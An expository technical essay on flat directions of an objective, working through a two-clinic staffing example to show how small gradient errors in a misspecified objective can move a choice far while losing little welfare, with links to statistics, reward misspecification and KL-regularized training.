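# Large changes in behavior and small welfare losses along flat directions of an objective

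## What does it mean for an objective to be flat in some directions?

An objective is a function that assigns a number to every choice open to a decision maker, and an optimizer searches for the choice with the highest number. The optimizer may be a person with a spreadsheet, a firm setting its prices, or a training procedure that adjusts a neural network. Moving away from the best choice lowers the objective's value, usually at different rates in different directions. A direction is steep if a small move lowers the value a lot, and flat if even a large move lowers it only a little. Objectives are seldom exactly right, because people have to write them down or estimate them from data, and a small error can move the optimizer's choice far along a flat direction while hardly changing the objective's value.

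"Objective" here means the function that the optimizer maximizes, which may differ from what people value. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) gives the example of models that predict where crime is most likely to occur, as a proxy for some further aim. Nothing inside the model distinguishes the proxy from the aim, so the proxy is the objective that the optimizer maximizes.

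### Two clinics

Suppose a planner assigns staff to two clinics, A and B. Each additional staff member at either clinic gives patients about 5 points of benefit, and this benefit declines only slowly as the clinic grows. With fewer than 100 staff in total, the planner misses out on care that would have cost very little, while beyond 100 each new hire quickly becomes expensive. The best plan has 50 people at each clinic.

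If the planner moves ten people from B to A, leaving 60 at A and 40 at B, the plan is 1 point worse than the best one. If the planner instead hires ten more people for each clinic, giving 60 at each, the plan is 1,000 points worse. Both changes alter each clinic's staff by ten, so on a graph with A's staff on one axis and B's on the other, the two plans are equally far from the optimum but in different directions.

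To write this down, let s be the distance moved along the direction in which both clinics grow together (the total), and d the distance moved along the direction in which A grows as B shrinks (the split). Both are unit directions, meaning that one step along either has length one on the map. If W* is the value of the best plan, the objective is

W = W* − ½(10s² + 0.01d²).

For the move to 60 and 40, s = 0 and d = √200, or about 14, so the formula gives the loss of 1 point. Fractions of a person represent part-time staff.

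### Slope, curvature and the Hessian

The gradient is the list of an objective's slopes, one for each variable. For the planner, these slopes are how much the objective rises with one more person at A and how much it rises with one more at B. At the top of a smooth hill, every slope is zero.

Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes as one moves. *Rejoinder* (2020), a contribution to a debate about learning decision rules from data, explains it as the penalty for deviating slightly from optimality, and adds that high curvature helps a decision maker whose data are noisy. It helps because a sharp peak is easier to locate through noise than a broad one. In the clinic example, one step along the total takes the slope in that direction from 0 to −10, so the curvature is 10. One step along the split takes the slope in that direction from 0 to −0.01, so the curvature is 0.01.

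The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, holds the curvature in every direction at once. Each entry records how the slope in one variable changes as another variable (or the same one) grows. At a maximum the objective curves downward, so it is convenient to flip the sign and write H for the negative of the Hessian, which makes the curvatures positive. For the clinics, H has 5.005 in its two diagonal places and 4.995 in the other two:

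H = [5.005, 4.995; 4.995, 5.005].

The flat direction is hard to see from these entries. A planner who varied the staff of A alone would find a curvature of about 5, and the same for B alone. The curvature is small only when one clinic gains the staff that the other loses. We can find such combinations with eigenvectors. An eigenvector of H is a direction in which a move changes the gradient only along that same line, and its eigenvalue is the curvature there. The eigenvectors of H include the directions of greatest and least curvature, which here are the total, with eigenvalue 10, and the split, with eigenvalue 0.01. For any other unit direction v, the curvature is vᵀHv, which always lies between the smallest and largest eigenvalues. *Chapter 2* of Grosse's course notes on neural networks introduces vᵀHv as a measure of how fast a function curves along v.

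The condition number is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, in this case 1,000. A condition number near 1 means the objective has no especially flat direction.

Whether a direction counts as flat depends on the units of the variables. If the planner counted A's staff in people and B's in weekly hours, the eigenvalues and their ratio would change even though the clinics had not. Grosse and Ba, in *CSC421/2516 Lectures 7–8*, advise rescaling data in arbitrary units such as feet or seconds before training a network, because a poor choice of units can by itself make the curvature badly uneven. Calling a direction flat therefore assumes some way of comparing distances across variables. This is easy in the clinic example because both variables are measured in people.

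### A long thin ellipse

On the planner's map, the plans that are exactly 1 point worse than the best form an ellipse centered on 50 and 50. Its long axis runs from 60 and 40 to 40 and 60. Its short axis reaches only about a third of a person more, or fewer, at each clinic. The ellipse is about 32 times as long as it is wide, and this ratio is the square root of the condition number. Plans with larger losses lie on bigger ellipses of the same shape around the first, like the contours of a long narrow ridge. Grosse and Ba minimize a cost, whereas the planner maximizes a benefit, so their ridge is upside down and they call it a ravine.

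The plans on and inside the ellipse form a near-optimal set with a tolerance of 1 point. Skaf and Boyd (2010) study such sets in general in *Techniques for exploring the suboptimal set*. When the objective is smooth and no constraint interferes, the set for a small tolerance is close to an ellipsoid whose shape depends only on the Hessian. A large set helps a designer, who can use a secondary aim to choose among many designs that perform nearly equally well, but it is a problem for someone estimating an unknown quantity, because very different values explain the data almost equally well.

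Sets of near-optimal solutions can be large. In one of Skaf and Boyd's numerical examples, with 30 variables and randomly generated data, they considered every solution within 1 percent of the best objective value. Across these solutions, the range of values a single variable could take was on average 2.5 times the size of its optimal value, and many variables could change sign.

Strongly uneven curvature is also common in practice. *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology* examined models of circadian rhythm, metabolism and cell signaling, using a function that measures how far a model's behavior departs from a reference as its parameters change. In all but one of the models, the eigenvalues spanned a factor of more than a million, so the ellipsoids were generally over a thousand times as long as they were wide. The eigenvalues were spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic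 scale, with no gap to separate the parameter combinations that matter from the rest. A direction is therefore flat only relative to other directions. *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* (2007), which calls steep directions "stiff" and flat ones "sloppy", gives fitting a plane to data by ordinary linear regression as a counterexample, since the eigenvalues are then all roughly the same size.

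Neural networks show a similar pattern. *Identifying Policy Gradient Subspaces* (2024) computed the Hessian for networks trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, and found that a few eigenvalues were large and most were close to zero. These eigenvalues describe only the training loss. Grosse notes that progress is slow along low-curvature directions, but that these directions may not matter for a given model, and that optimizing along them may even do harm by fitting noise in the training data.

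All of this relies on a local approximation. The formula for W keeps the squared terms and drops higher-order terms, so it is accurate near the optimum but can be badly wrong far from it. With 95 people in clinic A and 5 in clinic B, the formula gives a loss of about 20 points, but a real clinic with five staff might be unable to open at all. The approximation is least reliable along flat directions, because choices move far along them. Where a curvature is exactly zero, the squared term is zero, so the higher-order terms determine whether the objective rises or falls.

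Kinks and hard limits also change how the near-optimal set grows with the tolerance. Skaf and Boyd contrast the smooth case with a piecewise linear objective under linear constraints. The near-optimal set then has straight edges, the best choice may lie on its boundary, and for small tolerances its width grows in proportion to the tolerance. In the smooth case the width grows with the square root of the tolerance, so even a small tolerance admits distant choices.

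### How an objective gets the wrong slope

Suppose the planner gives benefits at clinic A a weight of 1.02 when the intended weight is 1. One more person at A then appears to add 5.1 points instead of 5. At 50 and 50, the intended objective is level in every direction, but the specified objective slopes upward toward more staff at A by 0.1 points per person. The gradient error is the difference between the specified slope and the intended slope.

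This error is in the direction of clinic A, halfway between the directions of the total and the split, so it has a component of about 0.07 along each. The choice moves further along the split because the curvature there is only 0.01, compared with 10 along the total.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) would class the planner's mistake as misweighting, where the specified and intended objectives contain the same considerations but weight them differently. The paper's example is a traffic objective that combines commute time with acceleration, a proxy for carbon emissions. It also describes errors of scope. A city that finds it too costly to monitor speed on every road may monitor only the highways, and so push congestion onto local streets. An error of scope can make the specified objective completely flat in a direction where the intended one is not, whereas misweighting changes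 how steep the objective is.

A mistake can be rare or slight by one measure without being a small error in the gradient. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings, one of which makes two trains collide. An agent whose valuation matches the human one on the other three settings, but ranks the crash highest, will choose the crash. Because the settings are discrete, there is no gradient for a local analysis to use. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case in which severe misalignment results when the specified reward mixes what people want for its own sake with even a small share of what is merely useful for getting it. Curvature at the intended optimum can't predict jumps like these, because it describes the objective only near that optimum, and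 the optimizer may end up at a different one.

### How far, how costly, and for whom

When the error is a small gradient error, two of its effects are easily confused. The displacement is how far the choice moves, and the own loss is how much welfare is lost by that move, as measured by the intended objective. *The Price of Relearning* (2026) bounds each separately, though both bounds start from the same gap between two gradients. Armstrong (2026), in *Information Requirements for Service Allocation and Aggregate Verification*, likewise distinguishes the distance between the service a person prefers and the one they receive from the resulting loss of utility. In his model, the loss is exactly proportional to the squared distance when every direction has the same curvature, so either quantity can be inferred from the other. When the curvatures differ, one quantity gives only a range for the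 other, and for the two clinics the ends of that range differ by a factor of a thousand.

So an observer cannot infer a large loss to the planner from a split of 60 and 40 where it should be 50 and 50, or a small change in the split from a loss of 1 point.

A small loss in total welfare can conceal large gains and losses that offset one another. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) distinguishes total welfare from each person's welfare for AI systems trained on human ratings. Relative to a system that maximizes total welfare, the total can only fall or stay the same, but each person's welfare may rise or fall. In the clinic example, when ten people move from B to A, patients at A gain 49.5 points and patients at B lose 50.5, so the own loss, which is the fall in total welfare, is 1 point.

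The planner's sum includes both of those figures, but it does not include omitted values, which are things people care about, or people affected, that the objective leaves out. Suppose the objective counts the care that patients receive but not their journeys. If a patient who lives beside clinic B and has no car must now cross town to clinic A, the 1 point does not include the burden of that journey.

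## How far does an error move the choice, and what does the move cost?

For a quadratic objective like the planner's, the gradient error and the Hessian determine both the displacement and the own loss exactly. Let x be the plan (the staff at A and at B), x* the best plan by the intended objective, and W* its value. The intended objective is

W(x) = W* − ½(x − x*)ᵀH(x − x*).

Write g for the gradient error, and suppose for now that it is the same at every plan. The specified objective is then W(x) + gᵀx, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the choice. The intended objective has slope −H(x − x*) at x, so the specified objective is level where

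g − H(x − x*) = 0, which gives x − x* = H⁻¹g.

This is the displacement. The optimizer moves away from x* until the true objective falls steeply enough to cancel the error. Substituting the displacement into W gives the own loss:

W* − W(x) = ½(H⁻¹g)ᵀH(H⁻¹g) = ½gᵀH⁻¹g.

Since H⁻¹g is the displacement, the own loss is half the product of the gradient error and the displacement. Along an eigenvector of H with curvature k, an error of size g moves the choice by g/k and causes a loss of g²/(2k). The own loss is the sum of these losses over all the eigenvectors.

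The factor of one half arises because the slope of the intended objective changes steadily from 0 to −g as the choice moves away from x*. The loss accumulates along this slope, so it equals the area of a triangle with base g/k and height g. Over the same move, the error adds g × g/k of apparent benefit, twice the true loss. A planner who checks the new plan against the specified objective therefore sees an improvement equal to the actual loss.

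Doubling the error doubles the move and quadruples the loss. Halving the curvature doubles both.

### The clinics again

Suppose the planner's gradient error is 0.1 along the total and 0.1 along the split. The planner then overvalues each person at A by about 0.14 points and values people at B correctly. Giving A's benefits a weight of 1.028 instead of 1 would produce roughly the same error.

| Direction | Curvature | Gradient error | Move | Own loss |
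|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| Split | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.5 |

The planner ends up with about 57 people at A and 43 at B. A move of 10 along the split shifts about 7 staff from B to A, because each step along that direction moves about 0.7 of a person. A move of 10 along the total would have added 7 people at each clinic, with a loss of ½ × 10 × 10² = 500 points.

The error moves the choice nowhere near that far along the total, because after a hundredth of a step the intended objective is already falling fast enough to cancel the error. Moving a given distance along the split causes a thousandth of the loss that the same distance along the total would, but a given gradient error causes a thousand times more loss along the split. Whether losses are small along flat directions therefore depends on how one measures the error.

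A mistake in the weight also changes the curvature slightly. The error is 2.8 percent of the benefit of another person at A, so it shrinks slightly as A grows and that benefit declines. The exact displacement is the gradient error at x* multiplied by the inverse of the specified objective's H. The loss still depends on the intended objective's H. For the clinics, the correction only reduces A's gain from 7.08 people to 6.98.

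### Errors that come from data

A planner who estimates benefits from patient records will make a different gradient error with each sample of records. If the error along some direction has average b and standard deviation σ, the average loss is (b² + σ²)/(2k), because the loss depends on the square of the error. Along the split, an error with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 causes an average loss of 0.5 points, even though the average displacement is zero.

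Research on data-driven decisions calls the own loss "regret". *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the true expected cost of a decision minus the true expected cost of the best decision. The paper compares two ways of using an imperfect statistical model. The traditional method fits the model to the data as well as possible and then optimizes, while an integrated method picks the model parameters that lead to the lowest-cost decisions on the data. The integrated method is less likely to produce large regrets when the model is wrong enough, but the traditional method can do better when the model is nearly right.

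The two terms b² and σ² help explain why neither method is always better. *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) adds a third method, which minimizes the average cost over the observed data without a model. When the model's error is about as large as the noise in the data, this third method has the least bias and the traditional method has the least variance. The integrated method has intermediate bias and variance, and which of the three has the lowest regret depends on the problem.

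Some errors in a model hardly affect the decision. If the planner overstates A's benefits by 100 points at every staffing level, the slopes don't change, so the plan doesn't either. Lan and colleagues identify a less obvious case, in which reality differs from the model in a way that changing the model's parameters could imitate. Fitting the model then compensates for most of the error, and the remaining bias in the decision is negligible compared with the noise.

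### A bound for any objective

The formulas so far assume a quadratic objective. A weaker result holds for any function W. Let z be a choice that does at least as well as x* on the specified objective. Then

W(z) + gᵀz ≥ W(x*) + gᵀx*,

W(x*) − W(z) ≤ gᵀ(z − x*) ≤ |g| |z − x*|.

The second line rearranges the first, and the vertical bars denote length. The own loss therefore never exceeds the gradient error times the displacement. The proof doesn't use the slope or curvature of W, so W can have several peaks, kinks or jumps. The allowed choices can be restricted, even to a list of separate options, as long as x* is among them. The optimizer only has to find a choice that scores at least as well as x* on the specified objective, even if another choice scores higher.

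In the quadratic case the loss is half of gᵀ(z − x*), but with more than one peak the loss can be nearly all of gᵀ(z − x*). Suppose closing clinic B saves rent worth 19 points. By the quadratic formula, sending all 100 people to A is 25 points worse than the best plan, a 50–50 split, so with the rent saved it is only 6 points worse. The planner who overvalues each person at A by 0.14 points overestimates the benefit of having 50 more people there by about 7.1 points. To this planner, closing B looks 1.1 points better than the 50–50 split, while moving 7 people to A looks only 0.5 points better. The planner therefore closes B and loses 6 points, close to the maximum possible loss of gᵀ(z − x*), which is about 7.1 points here.

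This bound is useful only if we know how far the choice moves, because a tiny error times a very long move can still be a large loss.

### Quadratic growth

To bound how far an error moves the choice, we need to assume something about how quickly the intended objective falls as the choice moves away from the optimum. Bonnans and Shapiro (2000) study general parameter-dependent problems in *Stability and Sensitivity Analysis*, a chapter of their textbook on perturbed optimization problems. The standard result for a linear error and finitely many variables is short enough to prove here.

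Suppose that for every allowed choice x within distance r of x*,

W(x) ≤ W* − (k/2)|x − x*|².

This is the quadratic growth condition (the loss grows at least as fast as a quadratic). If |g| is less than kr/2, the specified objective has a local optimum z with

|z − x*| ≤ 2|g|/k, and an own loss of at most 2|g|²/k.

*Non-existence of perturbed solutions under a second-order sufficient condition* (Wachsmuth, 2022) gives a proof that needs only the general bound from the last section. Let z be the choice within distance r of x* that is best by the specified objective. Quadratic growth makes the loss at z at least (k/2)|z − x*|², while the general bound makes it at most |g| |z − x*|. Dividing by |z − x*| limits the move to 2|g|/k, and substituting this into the general bound limits the loss to 2|g|²/k.

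These limits are looser than the exact formulas. If the objective is quadratic with the same curvature k in every direction, the limit on the move is twice the actual move, and the limit on the loss is four times the actual loss. For the clinics, k has to be 0.01 because the growth condition must hold even in the flattest direction. The limits are then 28 for the move and 4 points for the loss, while the actual figures are 10 and 0.5.

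Each assumption matters:

- **Growth.** This fails if the objective is exactly level along some direction. Wachsmuth takes the usual test for it from Bonnans and Shapiro's textbook: no small allowed move from x* gives a first-order gain, and the objective has positive curvature in every allowed direction where it is level or nearly level. If x* lies against a limit, such as a legal minimum number of staff, the objective may fall at a steady rate as one moves away from the limit. It needs no curvature in those directions.

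- **A small enough error.** The condition |g| < kr/2 keeps z strictly inside the region where growth holds. For the clinics it means that r must be more than 28, so growth must hold at least as far as the plan with 70 people at A and 30 at B.

- **A local optimum.** The result doesn't rule out a better choice further away. When closing B saves rent, growth with k = 0.01 still holds out to 70 and 30, and there is still a local optimum near 57 and 43. A planner who improves the plan in small steps from 50 and 50 will stop there, but one who compares every possible plan will close B.

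- **Finitely many variables.** Wachsmuth constructs a problem in which the choice includes a whole function, and shows that the result fails. The original problem has a best choice that passes the curvature test. After even the smallest linear error of a certain kind, no local optimum exists, because one can always improve the choice by making the function switch faster between its upper and lower limits. Two staffing numbers can't produce this problem, but a schedule in continuous time might.

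If the error is a nonlinear function of the choice, its steepest slope can replace |g| in the argument. *Robust Solutions of Nonlinear Least Squares Problems via Min-max Optimization* (2024) uses this kind of bound to compare ordinary least-squares fits with robust fits, which guard against the worst data errors up to a size δ. Under quadratic growth, the distance from an ordinary fit to the nearest robust one is at most proportional to δ. The bound also covers cases where several robust fits are equally good, because it measures the distance to the nearest one.

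Domínguez Corella and Lê (2024), in *On the growth of nonconvex functionals at strict local minimizers*, prove that no assumption weaker than growth is enough for bounds of this type. They show that three conditions are equivalent around a strict optimum: growth, a displacement at most proportional to the error, and a loss at most proportional to the error squared.

Their theorem also covers optima that are flatter than a quadratic. If the loss grows at least as fast as the distance to the power p, the displacement is at most proportional to |g| to the power 1/(p − 1), and the loss to |g| to the power p/(p − 1). Suppose the split had zero curvature at the optimum and a move of m cost m⁴/20,000. A move of 10 would still cost 0.5 points. An error of 0.1 would move the choice by 7.9 and cost 0.2 points, not very different from the quadratic case. But an error a thousand times smaller would still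 move it by 0.79, compared with 0.01 in the quadratic case. So where the curvature is zero, reducing the error shrinks the move much less.

Quadratic growth at x* limits the distance between x* and each displaced choice, but two nearly equal errors can still lead to quite different choices. This matters to a planner who revises the weights every year. If the objective consists of straight segments joined at corners, a tiny revision can shift the best plan from one corner to the next. A solution is "tilt-stable" if it moves smoothly enough to rule out such jumps. *Geometric characterizations of Lipschitz stability for convex optimization problems* (2024) connects tilt stability to the stronger condition that quadratic growth holds at the displaced solutions as well as at x*.

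### When the move is too long for the formulas

The formulas g/k and g²/(2k) use the curvature at x*, so they hold only if the curvature stays constant until the choice stops moving. Suppose the curvature along the split is 0.01 for the first 8 steps and zero after that. The intended objective then never falls faster than 0.08 points per step, so an error of 0.1 always outweighs it. The choice keeps moving until clinic B has no staff left, about 71 steps away, and the own loss is 5.3 points. The local formulas would give a move of 10 steps and a loss of 0.5 points. With an error of 0.07 they would be exactly right, because the choice would stop after 7 steps, before the curvature changes.

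The formulas can also overestimate the move and the loss. If the curvature rises to 0.1 after 5 steps, perhaps because B begins to have trouble covering its shifts, an error of 0.1 moves the choice by only 5.5 steps, and the loss is only 0.16 points.

Limits on the choice also change the result. If A's building holds only 53 people, the planner with the error from the table stops at 53 and about 47, and the loss is 0.09 points instead of 0.5. The specified objective still slopes upward toward more staff at A, so the condition that gave H⁻¹g no longer holds. *Quadratic convergence of an SQP method for some optimization problems* (2025) proves a bound for quadratic problems with convex limits, where any mixture of two allowed choices is also allowed. If the curvature is at least k in every direction between allowed choices, an error of size |g| moves the solution by at most |g|/k, whether or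 not a limit binds.

The choice may not move at all when x* lies at a kink or a corner and the intended objective falls at some minimum rate per step in every allowed direction. *On the geometry of sharp minima* (2026) proves that any linear error smaller than this rate leaves the optimum unchanged. Suppose each clinic loses 0.2 points for each person its staff is above or below 50, because changes of staff disrupt patients' care. Moving one person from B to A then lowers the intended objective by at least 0.4 points, while the planner's error makes the move look only 0.14 points better. The plan therefore stays at 50 and 50, even though the smooth part of the objective is as flat along the split as before.

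## Is the loss along a flat direction always small?

Whether the loss is smaller along a flat direction than along a steep one depends on what we hold fixed. In the clinics example, the loss along the flat direction was smaller for the same move but larger for the same gradient error. If instead the objective's value, rather than its slope, is nearly right at every plan, the loss has an upper limit that doesn't depend on curvature.

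### An objective that is nearly right everywhere

Let F be the specified objective, and suppose that it differs from the intended objective W by at most e at every plan. If z is the plan with the highest F, then

W(z) ≥ F(z) − e ≥ F(x*) − e ≥ W* − 2e.

The own loss is therefore at most 2e, however flat or steep the objective is. Along a direction with curvature k, the choice can still move as far as 2√(e/k), the distance at which the loss reaches 2e. If the planner's valuation of every plan is within 0.25 points of the truth, the loss is at most 0.5 points, which allows a move of 10 steps along the split but only 0.3 steps along the total.

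An error can move the choice that far only if it understates the value of the best plan and the plans around it, and overstates the value of a distant one. A constant error in slope has a different shape, and the resulting error in value grows with each step. At 0.1 points per step, it reaches 7 points by the time clinic B has no staff.

The limit of 2e treats overestimates and underestimates alike, although overestimates are more dangerous. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a finer bound that separates them. The loss is at most the largest overestimate of any plan, plus the amount by which the objective underestimates the best plan. (A different good plan can take the place of the best one in this sum, if we add its own shortfall.)

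An objective can be accurate for nearly every plan and still cause a large loss. Suppose the planner values every plan correctly except the one with 95 people at A and 5 at B, which it overvalues by 21 points. By the quadratic formula, that plan is 20.25 points worse than the best one, so the planner adopts it and loses that amount. If the planner had instead undervalued every plan except the best one by 21 points, it would have chosen the best plan and lost nothing.

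Buckman and his coauthors study programs that learn how to act from a fixed set of data, and they expect that these programs will often greatly overestimate how good a policy is. Bad policies vastly outnumber good ones, and the data contain little information about most policies, so some bad policy will probably be rated excellent by mistake. They base this on reasoning about typical tasks rather than a measurement, though they cite other researchers who observed overestimation alongside poor performance on standard benchmarks.

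### When the error depends on the curvature

Comparing directions at a fixed gradient error assumes that the error has nothing to do with the curvature. Often the two are related. Suppose the gradient error along a direction with curvature k is ckᵖ, where c is a constant. Dividing by k gives the move, and the formula g²/(2k) gives the loss:

move = ckᵖ⁻¹, own loss = ½c²k²ᵖ⁻¹.

The last column of the table compares the split with the total, whose curvature is a thousand times higher.

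| p | Source of the error | Move grows as | Loss grows as | Split compared with total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Constant error in slope | 1/k | 1/k | Move and loss 1,000 times larger |
| ½ | Sampling error in maximum likelihood | 1/√k | Same for every k | Move 32 times longer, same loss |
| ¾ | Target that costs money to locate | 1/k^¼ | √k | Move 5.6 times longer, loss 32 times smaller |
| 1 | Error in the target point | Same for every k | k | Same move, loss 1,000 times smaller |

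As the curvature approaches zero, the move can grow without limit while the loss vanishes, but only if p is strictly between ½ and 1. If p is ½ or less, the loss doesn't vanish, and if p is 1 or more, the move doesn't grow.

A constant error in slope (p = 0) tilts the whole objective. *Complete Characterizations of Tilt Stability in Nonlinear Programming under Weakest Qualification Conditions* (2015) gives an exact formula for how far a small tilt can move the optimum per unit of error. If the choice is unrestricted, this distance is one divided by the smallest curvature, or 100 steps for the clinics. If a rule fixes the split, the formula excludes that direction and the distance falls to a tenth of a step.

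An error in the target, with p = 1, occurs when the planner correctly judges how large a loss deviations cause but aims at the wrong plan. A planner who works from an old survey might aim for 55 people at A and 45 at B. The planner then chooses exactly that plan, which is 7 steps from the best one, and the loss is 0.25 points. Aiming for 55 at each clinic would miss by the same distance but lose 250 points.

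Maximum likelihood, a standard way to fit a statistical model, chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Its objective is the logarithm of that probability, called the log-likelihood. The intended objective here is the average log-likelihood over all the samples that might have occurred, and the gradient error is the difference between the slope for the actual sample and the slope of that average. *Asymptotics of Maximum Likelihood without the LLN or CLT* (2012) sets out the standard conditions under which the variance of this error equals the curvature. The equality holds for a correct model because the model's probabilities add up to one whatever the parameters are. Differentiating that sum twice links the variance of the slope to the average curvature.

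The typical gradient error is then √k, so the average loss is k/(2k), or half a unit of log-likelihood, in every direction. For example, if someone estimates a mean from n measurements with standard deviation s, the curvature is n/s². If s is ten times larger, the curvature is a hundred times lower and the estimate is typically ten times further off, but the average loss is still one half.

*Penalized maximum likelihood estimation and effective dimension* (2012) states Wilks's classical result that twice the gain in log-likelihood from fitting the parameters approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per parameter. Its mean is the number of parameters, so each parameter adds half a unit to the log-likelihood on average. This is the apparent gain on the observed data, which equals the true loss in the quadratic case.

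This pattern explains how a model can predict well when its parameters are almost unknown. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (2015) points out that the uncertainty in an individual parameter may even be infinite. Predictions can still be precise if they depend on the same steep combinations of parameters as the data.

Other kinds of sampling error need not follow this rule. In the general decision problems that Lan and colleagues study, the noise comes from the slope of the cost on each observation, and the variance of that noise need not match the curvature. Patient records could be as noisy about the split as about the total, and the planner would then be in the p = 0 case again.

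An exponent between ½ and 1 can arise when someone decides how much effort to spend on each direction. Suppose the planner can buy reports that each estimate either the best total or the best split, and that all reports cost the same and are equally noisy. To minimize the fees plus the expected loss, the planner should buy a number of reports on each direction proportional to √k. That is 32 times as many about the total as about the split, because accuracy along the split is worth less. The plan is therefore less accurate along the split, and the errors follow the row with p = ¾.

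### Why steep objectives help with noisy data

The row with p = 0 also explains Kallus's remark in his *Rejoinder* that high curvature helps decisions made from noisy objectives. Doubling the curvature doubles the penalty for a mistake of a given size, but it also halves the size of the mistake. Because the penalty is proportional to the square of that size, the overall effect is to halve the loss. In maximum likelihood this advantage disappears because the noise grows with the curvature.

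Kallus was replying to a comment on his proposed method for learning which treatment to give each patient. The method trains on a reweighted population that emphasizes patients for whom the data are most informative. If one of the rules under consideration is best for every patient, reweighting doesn't change which rule is best. But Li, Li and Luedtke (2020) objected in *Discussion of Kallus (2020) and Mo, Qi, and Liu (2020)* that it can change the curvature of the objective. Near the best rule, the loss in the real population divided by the loss in the reweighted one equals the ratio of their curvatures. If reweighting makes the objective a hundred times flatter, a loss of 0.01 in the reweighted population can mean a loss of 1 in the real one.

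In his reply, Kallus distinguished the curvature of the training objective, k₁, which determines how far the learned rule is from the best one, from the curvature in the population where people apply the rule, k₂, which determines the loss from that distance. If the noise in the training slope has standard deviation σ, the average loss in use is k₂σ²/(2k₁²). This loss is therefore smallest when the objective is sharply curved in training and flat in use.

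It is less clear how to use this. Li and colleagues reported simulations in which accounting for curvature helped, but Kallus disagreed with their interpretation and reran part of the study. In a scenario designed to make his weights perform badly, uniform weights had an average loss of 0.005, his weights 0.012, and one of Li and colleagues' two curvature-based methods 0.011. In another scenario the losses were, in the same order, 0.033, 0.007 and 0.022. No practical method did well in every scenario. Kallus concluded that estimating curvature was promising but needed more work.

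### Limits on how far the choice can move

If the gradient error g is constant and the choice has no limits, the loss g²/(2k) grows without bound as the curvature k approaches zero. Real choices have limits. If the choice can move at most a distance D, the loss is g²/(2k) only while k is above g/D. Below that curvature, the choice moves the full distance D and the loss is ½kD², which falls to zero when the direction is exactly flat.

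The loss therefore rises as the direction gets flatter, peaks at ½gD when k = g/D, and then falls to zero. For the clinics, D is about 70.7, the distance from the best plan to the plan with everyone at A. With a gradient error of 0.1 along the split, the results are:

| Curvature along the split | Move | Own loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 0.0014 | 70.7 | 3.5 |
| 0.0001 | 70.7 | 0.25 |
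| 0 | 70.7 | 0 |

At a curvature of 0.0001, the planner empties clinic B, but the loss is half what it was at the original curvature of 0.01. The loss is largest along directions that are just flat enough for the error to move the choice all the way to the limit.

The peak of ½gD holds for constant curvature. In the earlier example where the curvature vanished after 8 steps, the error and the limit were the same, but the loss was 5.3 points. The general bound still applies to an objective of any shape, so the loss stays below gD, about 7.1 points.

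A similar limit appears in the theory of training language models on human feedback. A common method trains a reward model on people's ratings, then maximizes the reward minus a penalty for departing from a reference model. The penalty is 1/η times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A larger η means a weaker penalty and less curvature. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) proved in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* that, in the hardest cases, the number of ratings needed to bring the loss down to ε must grow at least as fast as the smaller of η/ε and 1/ε².

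The term η/ε matches the quadratic formula. The squared error in the learned reward is inversely proportional to the number of ratings, and dividing it by a curvature of about 1/η gives the loss. Once η exceeds 1/ε, weakening the penalty further no longer raises the minimum number of ratings. The model can at most put all its probability on one response, so a small error in the reward can cause only a proportionally small loss.

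*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) finds the same change of regime when a learner chooses among K options for T rounds. The bound on the learner's total loss is proportional to η while η is below √(T/K), and does not depend on η above that point. With 100 options and 10,000 rounds, the change comes at η = 10. In the clinic example, the loss instead falls back to zero because plans along an exactly flat split are all equally good, whereas the learner's options still have different rewards once the penalty is negligible.

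Adding a penalty to create curvature also changes what counts as a loss because, as *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) warns, the penalty's strength alters the objective. With a strong enough penalty, the best policy nearly matches the reference policy, and a learner can reach the required accuracy without any data. The learned policy then has a tiny loss on that objective but may earn much less reward than one trained with a weaker penalty.

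### Adding up many flat directions

Small losses in each direction can add up to a large one. Suppose a health service runs 1,000 pairs of clinics like A and B, and makes a gradient error of 0.1 along the split of every pair. Each pair loses half a point, so the service loses 500 points. It would lose the same amount by hiring seven unneeded people at both clinics of a single pair, but someone would probably notice that mistake.

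The losses add up this way because each pair has its own error. If the gradient error over all 1,000 splits together has length 0.1, the loss is still only half a point, because it depends on the squared length of the error. In this example, adding directions increases the loss only if it also adds error.

When the curvatures differ, the directions that contribute most to the loss depend on the source of the error. *The limitations of model-based experimental design and parameter estimation in sloppy systems* (2016) approximates the eigenvalues of models with many flat directions as a series in which each is a fixed fraction of the one before. If seven directions have curvatures 10, 1, 0.1 and so on down to 0.00001, a gradient error of 0.1 in each, with no limit on the move, causes a total loss of about 556 points. The flattest direction accounts for 90 percent of it. If the target is instead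 off by the same amount along each direction, the steepest direction accounts for 90 percent of the loss. In maximum likelihood estimation, all seven contribute equally.

If the choice can move at most 70.7 steps along each direction, the total loss from the constant gradient error falls from 556 points to 3.3. Three quarters of that comes from the direction with curvature 0.001, which is close to the peak in the table above. The two flatter directions together contribute less than 0.3 points.

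### How large is the loss on average?

A planner who worries about the wrong weights might ask how much a typical error costs, without knowing anything about the curvature. Gancarova and Todd (2018), in *A Robust Robust Optimization Result*, answer this question for linear objectives. The true objective is wᵀx, and the optimizer instead maximizes vᵀx, where the vectors v and w point in directions an angle α apart. The set of allowed choices can have any shape, as long as it is closed and bounded. They compare the loss with the range, which is the difference between the best and worst values of the true objective over the allowed choices. Their theorem is

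average loss / average range = (1 − cos α)/2.

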